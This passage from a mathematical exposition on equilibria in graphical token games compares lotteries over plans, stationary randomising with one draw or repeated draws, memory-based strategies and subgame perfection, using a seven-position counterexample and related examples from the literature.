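None of these profiles leads to endless play. Milchtaich's proof for trees uses a part of the tree in which only one player's plan changes. Each change must improve the result within that part, so the plan can never return to what it was. No such part exists here, because *x* comes after *y* on some routes and before it on others, and the players at both positions keep changing their plans.

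The game does have equilibria, and the players could reach one from within the cycle. If player 3 chooses *t3* instead of *t4* at step 6, which is better for player 3, player 1 then gains by moving to *x*. The game ends at *t2*, player 1's favourite outcome. Player 2 could change the outcome only to *t1* or *t3*, both worse for player 2, and player 3 can no longer affect it.

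## What randomising restores and what it does not

The seven-position game has no pure equilibrium, but each player has only finitely many strategies, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In that equilibrium, each player chooses a complete plan at random before play begins. Players could instead randomise separately at each position where they have to move. Nash's theorem does not cover this kind of randomising, and the game may again have no equilibrium when players use it.

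### The conditions of Nash's theorem

Nash's theorem for finite games is a special case of a more general result, which appears in *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011). A game has an equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

- Each player's strategies form a compact and convex set. For strategies described by finitely many numbers, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its own boundary. Convex means that it contains every mixture of any two of its members.
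- Payoffs are continuous, so a small change in the players' strategies changes the payoffs only a little.
- Each player's best replies to any strategies of the others form a convex set, so a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply.

The usual version of the third condition is slightly stronger. It requires that a mixture of two strategies is never worse for the player than the worse of the two.

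The proof assigns to each profile the set of all profiles in which every player gives a best reply to it. An equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the sets are convex and nonempty, and limits of best replies are best replies to the limit. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Quantum Information* (2007) explains where the proof uses each condition. Compactness and continuity together ensure that a best reply exists. For example, without compactness, a player who may name any number below 1 and is paid that number has no best choice. Continuity also ensures that the condition on limits holds.

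Pure strategies in a finite game fail the first condition, because no pure strategy lies between heads and tails. Mixed strategies satisfy it. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from the pure strategies in it, so it is a best reply exactly when all of those pure strategies are. The best mixed replies are therefore all the mixtures of the best pure replies, as *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) notes, and they form a convex set. Expected payoffs are also continuous, since they are sums of products of probabilities.

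Averaging requires numbers, because a ranking of *a2* over *a1* and *a1* over *a3* doesn't determine whether a player prefers *a1* to an even chance of *a2* or *a3*.

### Three ways to randomise

In their paper on the seven-position game, Boros and colleagues give payoffs that fit the rankings:

| | *a1* | *a2* | *a3* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| **Player 2** | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
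| **Player 3** | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Four probabilities describe the players' separate lotteries:

- α is the chance that player 1 moves from *s* to *v* instead of *z*;
- β is the chance that player 2 moves from *v* to *w* instead of ending the game at *a1*;
- γ is the chance that player 2 moves from *w* to *z* instead of ending it at *a2*;
- δ is the chance that player 3 moves from *z* to *w* instead of ending it at *a3*.

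Boros and colleagues call such separate lotteries independently mixed strategies. There are two ways to carry them out. *Chess-Like Games May Have No Uniform Nash Equilibria Even in Mixed Strategies* (Boros, Gurvich and Yamangil, 2013) introduced the a priori realisation, in which the players draw a move for every position before play starts and repeat it whenever the token returns. Under the Markov realisation, they draw again at every visit. The table compares both with a single lottery over complete plans, for the seven-position game with these payoffs.

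| Type of randomising | Continuous payoffs? | Convex best replies? | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery over complete plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate lotteries, drawn once | Yes | No | No |
| Separate lotteries, drawn at every visit | No | Yes | No |

### One lottery over complete plans

Boros and colleagues do not give a mixed equilibrium, but we can calculate one from their payoffs. Suppose player 2 uses only two of the four plans. With probability *q*, player 2 "goes on", moving from *v* to *w* and from *w* to *z*. Otherwise player 2 "stops", choosing *a1* at *v* and *a2* at *w*. In equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between the plans they use.

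If player 2 goes on, both of player 1's moves lead to the same outcome, which is *c* or *a3* depending on player 3. If player 2 stops, moving to *v* gives player 1 a payoff of 1, and moving to *z* gives 12 with probability δ and 0 otherwise, so the two moves are equally good if δ = 1/12.

For player 2, going on then leads to *a3* with probability 11/12 and to *c* otherwise, which is worth 55/6, or about 9.17. Stopping is worth 9 if player 1 moves to *v* and 9.25 if player 1 moves to *z*, so its expected value is also 55/6 if α = 1/3.

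**Player 3.** If player 1 moves to *v*, player 3's choice matters only when player 2 goes on, and then moving to *w* gives player 3 a payoff of 10 instead of 1. If player 1 moves to *z*, ending the game gives 1, while moving to *w* gives 10 if player 2 goes on and 0 if player 2 stops. Player 3 is indifferent if (1/3) × 9*q* + (2/3) × (10*q* − 1) = 0, so *q* = 2/29.

Player 2's other two plans are both worth less than 9.17, so this is an equilibrium. Moving from *v* to *w* and ending at *a2* is worth 6.5, and ending at *a1* from *v* while planning to move from *w* to *z* is worth about 9.11. The game ends at *a3* with probability 110/174, at *a1* with probability 54/174 and at *a2* with probability 9/174. It never ends with probability 1/174.

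Player 2's choices at *v* and *w* are correlated, because player 2 either goes on at both positions or stops at both. If player 2 instead randomised separately at each position, going on with probability 2/29, the two inferior plans would each come up about 6 per cent of the time, and player 2's expected payoff would fall to about 8.99.

### Separate lotteries, drawn once

With separate lotteries drawn before play, the outcomes have these probabilities:

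- *a1*: α(1 − β)
- *a2*: (αβ + (1 − α)δ)(1 − γ)
- *a3*: (1 − α + αβγ)(1 − δ)
- *c*: (1 − α + αβ)γδ

For example, the token enters the cycle with probability 1 − α + αβ. If it does, and the players have drawn both moves that keep it there, play never ends.

Boros and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium of this kind. A shorter argument works for their payoffs. It starts from the fact that every plan played with positive probability in an equilibrium must be a best reply.

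Suppose first that player 1 always moves to *z*. If player 3 ever moves to *w*, player 2 should end the game there at *a2*, because the alternative is endless play. But then player 3 would do better to end the game at *a3*, so player 3 must always do that. This is a best reply only if player 2 sometimes plans to choose *a2* at *w*, since otherwise player 3 could have endless play. Player 1 then gets 0 and would gain by moving to *v*, which gives some chance of *a1* or *a2*.

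Now suppose that player 1 sometimes moves to *v*. For player 2, moving from *v* to *w* and then choosing *a2* is worse than stopping at both positions. If player 2 randomises separately at each position, this plan has probability β(1 − γ), which must be zero. So player 2 either always moves from *w* to *z* or always stops at *v*.

If player 2 always moves from *w* to *z* and sometimes moves from *v* to *w*, player 3 always moves to *w*, because doing so makes play endless. Player 2 then gets 0 from continuing and would gain by stopping.

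If player 2 always stops at *v* and player 1 sometimes moves to *z*, player 3 must sometimes move to *w*, because otherwise player 1 would get nothing from *z*. Player 2 then ends the game at *a2* whenever the token reaches *w*, so player 3 would do better to end it at *a3*.

That leaves the profiles in which player 1 always moves to *v* and player 2 always ends the game at *a1*. Player 3's choice no longer affects the outcome, but it affects whether the others want to switch. Player 2 could get 10(1 − δ) by going on, so stopping is at least as good only if δ is at least 1/10. Player 1 could get at least 11δ by moving to *z*, so δ must be at most 1/11. No value of δ satisfies both conditions.

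This last step depends on the exact payoffs, not just their rankings. If player 1's payoff from *a1* were 5 instead of 1, the rankings would stay the same but δ = 1/4 would satisfy both players, because player 1 could get at most 3 from *z* and player 2 could get only 7.5 by going on. The game would then have an equilibrium that always ends at *a1*, but still no pure one. The proof by Boros and colleagues also assumes two inequalities about how strongly players 2 and 3 prefer some outcomes to others, which the argument above does not use.

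Nash's theorem does not apply here because player 2's set of best replies is not convex, although payoffs are continuous. If α = 1/3 and δ = 1/12, as in the mixed equilibrium, player 2's only best replies are to go on at both positions or to stop at both. The strategy halfway between them, with β = γ = 1/2, gives all four plans equal probability and is worth only about 8.49.

When epsilon is small enough, the game does not even have an epsilon-equilibrium of this kind, meaning a profile in which no player can gain more than epsilon by switching. The largest gain available to any player varies continuously with the four probabilities, whose possible values form a compact set, so some profile minimises it. This minimum is positive, because a profile where it was zero would be an equilibrium. No epsilon-equilibrium of this kind exists for any epsilon below the minimum.

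If player 1 moves to *v*, player 2 ends the game at *a1* but plans to move from *w* to *z*, and δ = 2/21, neither player 1 nor player 2 can gain more than 1/21, and player 3 cannot change the outcome. The smallest possible value for these payoffs is therefore at most 1/21.

### Why separate lotteries cannot replace a lottery over plans

A 1953 theorem by Harold Kuhn seems to contradict this. *Game Theory* (2015) states that, in games with perfect recall, every lottery over complete plans can be replaced by local lotteries that give each outcome the same probability as the original lottery, whatever the other players do. If the theorem applied to player 2's lottery over plans, separate lotteries would be enough for an equilibrium.

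Perfect recall means that players remember their own earlier moves and everything they knew when they made them. A stationary strategy ignores this information, so at *w* player 2 must use the same lottery whether the token came from *v*, where player 2 had already moved, or from *z*. In the mixed equilibrium, player 2 always moves on to *z* if the token came from *v*, but moves on with probability only 2/29 if it came through *z* without visiting *v*. A player who remembered the route could reproduce this with local lotteries, but a single value of γ cannot.

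*Game Theory* shows the difference with a player who makes two choices and forgets the first before making the second. A lottery over plans can have the player choose left twice half the time and right twice the other half. A separate lottery for each choice cannot, because if each choice is sometimes left and sometimes right, the two will sometimes differ. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the theorem to players who are unaware of parts of the game, but still requires perfect recall.

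Forgetting can remove an equilibrium even in a version of matching pennies. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Bob submits a choice of heads or tails in advance and must confirm it on the day, when he no longer remembers it. He loses if his two choices differ; otherwise, he and Alice play matching pennies as usual.

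Suppose Bob uses separate lotteries. In an equilibrium, Alice must be indifferent between heads and tails, so Bob must confirm heads as often as tails. If he first chooses heads with probability *p*, he must therefore choose heads on the day with probability 1 − *p*. His choices differ with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is at least one half, so he loses more often than he wins. He would do better to make the same choice both times, but Alice could exploit a fixed choice. With a lottery over complete plans, Bob can choose heads twice or tails twice with equal probability, which restores the equilibrium.

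*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses a similar example of a forgetful player taking a penalty kick, but leaves out lotteries over plans because they would give the player a kind of memory. They would do the same for player 2 in the seven-position game, who does not have to remember the token's route but must draw one plan for both positions and keep to it. If two people who could not communicate controlled *v* and *w* for player 2, they would need a shared random signal.

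### A new draw at every visit

With a new draw at every visit, the chance of *a1* is still α(1 − β), since the token never visits *v* twice. The other probabilities change because the token can go round the cycle several times before someone ends the game. It completes *k* further rounds with probability (γδ)^*k*, and adding these terms for all *k* gives 1/(1 − γδ). So if γδ is below 1, the probabilities are:

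- *a2*: (αβ + (1 − α)δ)(1 − γ)/(1 − γδ)
- *a3*: (1 − α + αβγ)(1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)
- *c*: 0

If γ = δ = 1, nobody ends the game once the token enters the cycle. The chance of *c* is then 1 − α + αβ, and the chances of *a2* and *a3* are zero. Payoffs are not continuous, because for a token that starts on the cycle, the probability of endless play is 0 even when γ and δ are both 0.999, but 1 when both equal 1.

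This version has no equilibrium for any numerical payoffs that fit the rankings. Boros and colleagues prove it in six cases, which we can reduce to three:

- **Players 2 and 3 always keep the token moving (γ = δ = 1).** If the token ever enters the cycle, player 2 gains by ending the game at *a2*. If it never does, the game ends at *a1*, and player 1 gains by moving to *z*, which leads to *c*.
- **Player 3 sometimes ends the game (δ < 1).** Player 2 can get *a3* for certain by going on at both positions, because player 3 will eventually end the game. This is player 2's favourite outcome, so in an equilibrium *a3* must be certain. If player 2 always moves from *w* to *z*, player 3 gains by always moving to *w*, which gives *c*. If player 2 does not, *a3* can be certain only if player 1 always moves to *z* and player 3 always ends the game there. Player 1 then gains by moving to *v*, which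 gives some chance of *a1* or *a2*.
- **Player 3 never ends the game, but player 2 sometimes does at *w* (δ = 1 and γ < 1).** A token that enters the cycle ends at *a2*. If player 1 ever moves to *z*, player 3 gains by ending the game at *a3*. If player 1 always moves to *v*, player 2 must always stop there, because player 2 prefers *a1* to *a2*. But player 1 then gains by moving to *z*.

The second case shows why raising player 1's payoff from *a1* to 5 does not help here. With one draw, δ = 1/4 gives player 2 a 25 per cent chance of endless play after going on. With repeated draws, player 2 can keep returning the token until player 3 ends the game.

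This version has approximate equilibria for every epsilon, unlike the version with one draw. We can construct them from the payoffs above. Suppose player 1 moves to *v*, player 2 moves to *w* and then ends the game at *a2* with a small probability *e*, and player 3 always ends the game at *z*. The outcome is *a2* with probability *e* and *a3* otherwise.

- Player 1 gets 12*e* and would get 0 by moving to *z*.
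- Player 2 gets 10 − 9*e*. No outcome is worth more than 10 to player 2, so switching can gain at most 9*e*.
- Player 3 gets 1 − *e*. If player 3 sent the token back to *w*, player 2 would have another chance to end the game at *a2*. If player 3 always did so, *a2* would be certain and player 3 would get 0.

The profile is therefore a 9*e*-equilibrium. As *e* shrinks to zero, it approaches a profile in which player 2 never ends the game at *w*. Player 3 can then get 10 instead of 1 by moving to *w* every time. Player 3's best reply is to end the game for every positive *e* but to keep the token moving in the limit, a change that continuity would rule out.

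With only one draw, the same small *e* would hardly deter player 3, because player 2's move at *w* would already be fixed and would lead to endless play with probability 1 − *e*. With repeated draws, even a tiny chance of stopping is decisive if the token returns often enough.

Making a new random choice at each decision can help a player who forgets. In a well-known example that Fox and colleagues discuss, an absent-minded driver cannot tell which of two motorway exits is ahead. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Always driving on gives 1 and always leaving gives 0, but leaving with probability 1/3 at each exit gives 4/3 on average.

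This cannot happen in a token game, because the possible continuations are the same each time the token returns to a position. *On Nash-solvability of n-person graphical games under Markov's and a priori realizations* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) points out that with repeated draws, a player always has a pure strategy that is a best reply from every position at once. So the draws can affect what the other players want to do, but they never give a player more than that player's best pure strategy does.

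Gurvich and Naumova regard repeated draws as the more practical model. Its probabilities are also easier to compute. With one draw, the obvious method adds up the probabilities of all possible plays, and the number of plays can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. No fast method is known, and Gurvich and Naumova conjecture that none exists.

### Making endless play unlikely

A small chance of interruption can restore continuity. Suppose that whenever player 3 moves the token from *z* to *w*, play breaks off with probability *k* and counts as endless. If *k* is below 1/10, the seven-position game has an equilibrium with repeated draws. In it, player 1 moves to *z*, and player 2 plans to stop at *v*. Player 2 moves from *w* to *z* with probability (1 − 10*k*)/(1 − *k*), and player 3 moves from *z* to *w* with probability 9/(9 + *k*).

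If *k* is 1/100, these probabilities are 10/11 and 900/901. Players 2 and 3 are then indifferent between their moves on the cycle, and both expect a payoff of 1. Player 1 expects about 11.8 and would get only 1 by moving to *v*.

For every such *k*, the outcome is *a2* with probability 81/91, *c* with probability 9/91 and *a3* with probability 1/91. As *k* approaches zero, the probability that each player keeps the token moving approaches 1, but the outcome probabilities do not change. At the limit, neither player ever ends the game, so *c* abruptly becomes certain. We also cannot keep one of the earlier equilibria and remove the interruptions, because player 2 would then always move from *w* to *z* and wait for player 3 to end the game at *a3*.

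Discounting, which gives later payoffs less weight, also avoids the jump, because a very long play is then worth almost the same as an endless one. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) credits Fink and Takahashi with proving that discounted games always have an equilibrium in stationary strategies if players can randomise. Pure strategies still do not guarantee an equilibrium. In some three-player discounted games, every equilibrium includes irrational probabilities, so an exact solution may be impossible to write in fractions.

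Hansen and Sølvsten (2020) show in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that, without discounting, deciding whether a stationary equilibrium exists is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, even when the game has no chance moves. For pure strategies, by contrast, there are only finitely many profiles to check, although there may be a great many.

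### When each player controls one position

In a play-once game, a player's complete plan is a single move, so a lottery over plans is the same as a lottery at a position. Gurvich and Naumova observe that Nash's theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium if the players draw once. They suggest using this to find a simpler proof that play-once games have a pure equilibrium, by showing that players with full information do not need the lotteries.

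The theorem does not apply to play-once games with repeated draws, and in 2016 it was still unknown whether these always have an equilibrium. The theorem Boros and colleagues proved in 2025 settles this too, because it guarantees a pure equilibrium. Repeated draws never give a player more than their best pure strategy does, so nobody gains by starting to randomise.

The guarantee no longer holds if a chance move selects the starting position. Gurvich and Naumova's smallest example has the same structure as the game on *w* and *z*. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the token starts at *w* or *z*, and players 2 and 3 have the payoffs above. With one draw, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 moves from *w* to *z* with probability 1/19 and player 3 moves from *z* to *w* with probability 9/11. With repeated draws there is none:

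- If player 3 ever ends the game, player 2 should always return the token and wait for *a3*. Player 3 should then never end the game.
- If player 3 never ends the game, player 2 should end it at *a2*. Player 3 should then end it at *a3* when the token reaches *z*.

Gurvich and Naumova's second example is a ring like that of the three housemates, but with a grandmother, a mother and a girl. Each would most like the next person to do the chore, then to do it herself, then for the previous person to do it, and would least like nobody to do it. Chance decides who gets the chore first, and it could be any of the three.

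With repeated draws, an equilibrium exists exactly when the product of three ratios, one for each person, is less than 1, and there is then only one equilibrium. Each person's ratio is the amount she gains if the next person does the chore instead of her, divided by the amount she loses if the previous person does it instead.

If all three ratios equal *r*, each person passes the chore on with probability *r*. Suppose two of them each pass it on with probability *p*. If the third person passes it on, the previous person is *p* times as likely to end up doing it as the next person. For the third person, passing it on is then as good as doing it when *p* = *r*. If *r* is 1, this balance would require everyone to always pass the chore on, so nobody would ever do it.

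## What memory of past moves restores

Boros and colleagues exclude strategies that depend on the history of play, and their counterexample works only under this restriction. If a move may depend on the route the token has taken, the seven-position game has a pure equilibrium, and so does every other deterministic graphical game. But some of these equilibria depend on threats that would hurt the player who carried them out. If we rule out such threats, a pure equilibrium may not exist, even with unlimited memory.

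### One bit is enough for the seven-position game

Suppose the players adopt these plans:

- Player 1 moves from *s* to *z*.
- Player 3 ends the game at *a3* whenever the token reaches *z*.
- Player 2 moves from *v* to *w*. At *w*, player 2 ends the game at *a2* if the token has already visited *z*, and otherwise moves it to *z*.

The token goes from *s* to *z* and the game ends at *a3*. No player gains by switching:

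- **Player 1** can only move to *v* instead. The token then reaches *w* without having visited *z*, so player 2 sends it on to *z*, and the game still ends at *a3*.
- **Player 3** could move the token from *z* to *w*. It has now visited *z*, so player 2 ends the game at *a2*, which player 3 likes least.
- **Player 2** already gets *a3*, their favourite outcome.

Only player 2 needs memory, and only of one yes-or-no fact. With stationary strategies, player 2 must choose between two threats. If player 2 plans to move from *w* to *z*, this keeps player 1 from going to *v*, but player 3 can then make play endless. If player 2 plans to end at *a2* instead, this deters player 3, but player 1 then gains by going to *v*. Memory lets player 2 use each plan against the player it deters.

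We can also build the memory into the graph. Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025) note this for finite memory in general in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*. Here we only need to add one position, a copy of *w* with the same two moves, and redirect player 3's arrow out of *z* so that it leads to the copy. The token is then at the original *w* only if it has not yet visited *z*. The plans above are stationary on this larger graph, so whether a situation has a stationary equilibrium can depend on how much of the past we count as part of a position.

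### Why memory always gives a pure equilibrium

*Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes* (Thuijsman and Raghavan, 1997) gives the general argument. It uses a two-player game for each player, in which all the others work together to make that player's result as bad as possible. The two sides have opposed interests, so both have stationary strategies that are optimal from every position. Each position therefore has a level that the player can guarantee and that the others together can prevent the player from exceeding.

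These are the levels in the seven-position game:

| | At *s* | At *v* | At *w* | At *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | *a3* | *a3* | *a3* | *a3* |
| **Player 2** | *a2* | *a1* | *a2* | *a2* |
| **Player 3** | *a2* | *a2* | *a2* | *a3* |

In the equilibrium, each player starts with the strategy that guarantees their own level. If a player deviates, the others switch to the joint strategy that keeps that player from getting more than their level.

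Suppose Ann leaves the agreed path at a position *x* by moving to *y*. Her level at *y* cannot be better than her level at *x*, because from *x* she can guarantee her level at *y* by making that move. After she leaves, the others prevent her from getting more than her level at *y*. Staying on the path would have given her at least her level at *x*, because she was following a strategy that guarantees it, so she gains nothing by leaving. The players need to remember only whether anyone has left the path and who did so first.

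In the seven-position game, the players guarantee the levels by ending the game at *a1* from *v*, at *a2* from *w* and at *a3* from *z*. Player 1 can guarantee no more than *a3* with either move. If player 1 plans to move to *z*, we get the path and threats of the one-bit equilibrium. If player 1 plans to move to *v*, we get a second equilibrium, in which the game ends at *a1*. In this second equilibrium, player 3 ends the game at *a3* if the token comes from *s*, which deters player 1, and returns the token if it comes from *w*, which deters player 2.

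This works because the agreed plans and the joint punishment are both pure. Everyone notices a wrong move at once, whereas a player who was supposed to randomise could hide a deviation among the permitted moves. Each member of the coalition can also carry out their part of the punishment without a shared random signal. When players move simultaneously, the others may be unable to hold a player down to the outcome that player can guarantee. In a three-player example from Thuijsman and Raghavan, one player can guarantee only 1/2, but the other two, randomising independently, cannot keep that player below 3/4.

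The theorem covers games with chance moves in which players receive a payment at every move and care about the long-run average. A deterministic graphical game fits this description if each player receives their value for endless play at every move until a terminal is reached, and their value for that terminal at every move afterwards. The theorem also gives a pure equilibrium for the two-player game with average costs from "How endless play is scored, and the counterexamples this allows", which has none in stationary strategies.

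With infinitely many possible payoffs, even memory may not give an exact equilibrium. *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2014) describes a single player who receives 1 − 1/*t* for stopping at time *t* and nothing for never stopping. Whatever stopping time the player chooses, a later one would give a higher payoff. The paper also reports a theorem of Mertens and Neyman that every game in a very broad class of games with full information, including this one, has a pure epsilon-equilibrium for every positive epsilon.

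### Threats that nobody would carry out

The one-bit equilibrium depends on player 2's threat to end the game at *a2* if player 3 sends the token from *z* to *w*. But player 3 still plans to end the game at *a3* the next time the token reaches *z*, so player 2 would do better to send the token back. If player 3 expects this, the threat won't deter player 3 from sending the token to *w*.

The second equilibrium has a similar weakness. If player 2 goes on from *v* to *w* and then to *z*, player 3 is supposed to keep returning the token. If player 2 plans to end the game at *a2* when the token comes back, returning it gives player 3 their worst outcome, and player 3 would rather end at *a3*. If player 2 plans to keep the token moving, play never ends, and player 2 would rather have *a2*.

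A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. When players have memory, their plans must remain an equilibrium after every history, not only from every position. The seven-position game has no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium, however much the players remember. The cycle between *w* and *z* is enough to prove this, with player 2 ranking the outcomes *a3* > *a2* > *c* and player 3 ranking them *c* > *a3* > *a2*.

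Once the token is on the cycle, play continues only while both players keep moving it. From then on, players can remember only how many turns have passed, so a pure strategy is a list of the turns at which the player would end the game. Suppose two such lists form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

- **Player 3's list is infinite.** Whenever player 2 has the token, player 3 plans to end the game at some later turn. Player 2 can get *a3* by waiting for it, so player 2 never plans to stop. But then player 3 could get *c* by never stopping, and would prefer that.
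- **Player 3's list is finite or empty.** After the last turn on it, player 2 can no longer get *a3* by waiting. Player 2 must therefore always have another stop planned, since otherwise play would never end. But then player 3 can expect *a2* at every later turn and would gain by ending the game at *a3* first.

Both cases are impossible. A pure subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole seven-position game would have to remain an equilibrium after the token reaches the cycle, so the whole game has none either.

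### Almost credible threats

The game on *w* and *z* has the same structure as an example that Vieille and Solan used for the same purpose in *Deterministic multi-player Dynkin games* (2003). In Flesch and colleagues' version, Alice and Bob take turns, and either can stop the game. If Alice stops, she gets −1 and Bob gets 2. If Bob stops, she gets −2 and he gets 1. If nobody ever stops, both get 0. Alice ranks the outcomes as player 3 does, and Bob ranks them as player 2 does.

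In the seven-position game with fresh draws, randomising makes a threat almost credible. Alice always stops, and Bob stops with a small probability epsilon at each of his turns, which deters Alice from continuing. Neither player can gain more than epsilon by deviating after any history, so the profile is a stationary subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium. For small enough epsilon, no pure profile is a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium, even with memory.

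Even this equilibrium requires Bob to stop if his lottery selects "stop", which gives him 1, although he could get 2 by letting Alice stop at her next turn. Flesch and colleagues therefore consider a stricter condition, under which every move a player might make has to be within epsilon of the best one. They prove that no profile in this game meets the condition if epsilon is small enough.

They also change the game so that randomising no longer helps. At each turn, the player with the token can keep it or pass it to the other. If Alice eventually keeps it for ever, she gets −1 and Bob gets 2. If Bob eventually keeps it for ever, Alice gets −2 and he gets 1. If the token changes hands infinitely often, both get 0. The graph has two positions, each with a loop and an arrow to the other, but the endless plays have different payoffs.

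This game has no subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon below 1/7. In such an equilibrium, Bob would have to expect nearly 2 whenever he had the token. Keeping it forever would give him only 1, so after any history he could keep it forever with at most a small probability, and Flesch and colleagues show that this probability must be zero. But then Alice could get 0 by passing the token every time, and Bob could not expect nearly 2. In the earlier game, a single stop was enough to punish Alice, but here Bob has to keep the token forever, because keeping it for a finite time doesn't affect the payoffs.

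An ordinary pure equilibrium still exists without memory. If the token starts with Alice and both players plan to keep it whenever they have it, she gets −1 by keeping it and would get −2 by passing it to Bob.

Vieille and Solan also prove that games in which players take turns deciding whether to stop always have a subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium. This equilibrium can be pure unless the game is degenerate. The original game with Alice and Bob must therefore be degenerate.

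### If everyone likes endless play least

The proof about *w* and *z* uses Player 3's preference for endless play. *Perfect-Information Games with Lower-Semicontinuous Payoffs* (2010) proves that a pure subgame-perfect epsilon-equilibrium exists for every positive epsilon if the payoffs are bounded and lower-semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity means, roughly, that a play cannot be worth much more to a player than plays that agree with it for a very long time.

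In a deterministic graphical game, only endless play can violate this condition, because plays that reach the same terminal by the same route are identical. If every player likes endless play least, the condition holds. Since there are finitely many outcomes, we can choose an epsilon smaller than the difference between any two distinct payoffs, so a pure deviation that gains at most epsilon gains nothing. Every terminal game therefore has an exact pure subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players can remember the past.

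The restriction to stationary strategies makes a large difference here. A subgame-perfect equilibrium in stationary strategies is also called uniform. Boros and colleagues (2013) point out that some games have no pure uniform equilibrium, even with only two players who both like endless play least. They then give examples that have no uniform equilibrium even when players randomise.

Gurvich and Naumova's example of a grandmother, a mother and a girl in a ring shows how memory helps. Each wants the next person to do the chore, but would rather do it herself than leave it to the previous person. In a pure uniform equilibrium, anyone one place before a person who does the chore would have to pass it on, and anyone two places before would have to do it. Doing the chore and passing it on would have to alternate round the ring, which is impossible with three people.

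With memory, they can alternate in time instead. Whoever has the chore on an odd-numbered turn passes it on, and whoever has it on an even-numbered turn does it. Passing on an odd turn gives the best result, because the next person does the chore. Passing on an even turn is worse than doing the chore oneself, because the next person passes it on again and the previous person does it. These plans remain an equilibrium after any number of turns and require one bit of memory to record whether the turn is odd or even.

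### Players who only win or lose

If players care only about winning and losing, stationary strategies can be enough for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, prove this for games without chance moves in which each player has one of three kinds of goal:

- a reachability goal, which is to bring the token to a target at least once;
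- a safety goal, which is to keep it within a given set of positions;
- a simple recurring goal, which depends only on the set of positions visited infinitely often. For every winning set, either all its subsets or all its supersets must also be winning.

Different players may have different kinds of goal. The theorem gives a stationary profile, with fresh random draws at each visit, that is subgame-perfect from every position. Each player either wins with probability 1 or loses with probability 1 from any given start. An algorithm finds the profile in polynomial time, treating each terminal as a position with an arrow to itself:

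1. Take a strongly connected component with no exits and let everyone in it choose among their arrows with equal probability. The token then visits all its positions infinitely often, with probability 1.
2. If a player loses this way but could win somewhere in the component by moving differently, that player can keep the token in a part where they win whatever the others do. Fix the moves that achieve this, delete the player's other arrows there, and look again for a component with no exits. If there is no such player, settle the whole component with the random moves.
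3. Work backwards from the settled positions. If a player can move to a position from which they win, select that move. Delete a move to a position from which its owner loses, unless it is the only move left, in which case select it.
4. If no unsettled position has an arrow to a settled one, some unsettled positions now form a component with no exits. Return to step 1.

No player gains by using an arrow deleted in step 3, because it leads to a position from which that player loses and cannot do better. Random moves also protect the equilibrium, because they ensure that a reachability player reaches any target in the component, and that a safety player cannot avoid an unsafe position unless step 2 applies.

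This theorem does not apply to the game on *w* and *z* because its players distinguish three grades of outcome. Player 3 prefers endless play to *a3*, and *a3* to *a2*. If *a3* counted as a win for player 3, they would end the game there and have nothing more to gain. If it counted as a loss, like *a2*, player 3 could always return the token, since the threat of *a2* would no longer be a reason to stop. In either case, the game would have a pure equilibrium from both starts.

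This is true of deterministic graphical games in general. A player who wins when play never ends aims to avoid certain terminals, while one who loses when play never ends aims to reach certain terminals. Alluwaym and colleagues prove that nobody needs to randomise if all target and unsafe positions are terminals. So if every player only distinguishes wins from losses, there is a pure stationary equilibrium from every position, for any number of players. The forcing procedure already gave this result for two players with opposed goals.

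### A ring that needs randomising

If the targets are on a cycle, pure stationary strategies may not be enough. In an example from Alluwaym and colleagues, six players, *a* to *f*, stand in a circle, and each can pass the token to either neighbour. A player's neighbourhood is that player and the two next to them. Players *a*, *c* and *e* want the token to leave their neighbourhoods at some point, and *b*, *d* and *f* want it never to leave theirs.

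Suppose first that *a*, *c* and *e* all pass the token in the same direction, to *b*, *d* and *f* respectively. Then *b*, *d* and *f* each keep the token safe by passing it straight back. If the token starts at *a*, it goes back and forth between *a* and *b*, so *a* loses. But *a* could instead pass it to *f*, who passes it to *e*, outside *a*'s neighbourhood.

Otherwise, two of *a*, *c* and *e* pass towards the same player. We can call them *a* and *c*, both passing to *b*, and let *e* pass to *f*. Player *f* must then pass back to *e*. Player *d* has two choices:

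- If *d* passes to *e*, both *a* and *c* could win by passing away from *b*. But *b* must return the token to one of them, and that player loses by passing to *b*, so they gain by switching.
- If *d* passes to *c*, then *e* gains by passing to *d* instead of *f*, because the token then leaves *e*'s neighbourhood.

So no pure stationary profile is an equilibrium from every position. If all six players toss a coin at every turn to choose a neighbour, the token eventually visits everyone. Players *a*, *c* and *e* win, and none of the other three can prevent this alone, because their neighbours' coin tosses eventually carry the token away. Players with memory would not need coins, because games with goals of this kind have pure subgame-perfect equilibria with finite memory.

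The theorem does not extend to more complicated recurring goals. Alluwaym and colleagues return to the graph in which two players, each with two arrows, pass the token back and forth. If each player uses only one arrow in the long run, the game is matching pennies. If only one player keeps using both arrows, the other wins. If both do, both lose. A player who randomises always loses and could win by choosing the correct arrow, so there is no stationary equilibrium, pure or randomised. It is still unknown whether pure stationary equilibria always exist when all players have reachability goals, or when all have safety goals.

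### What chance moves change

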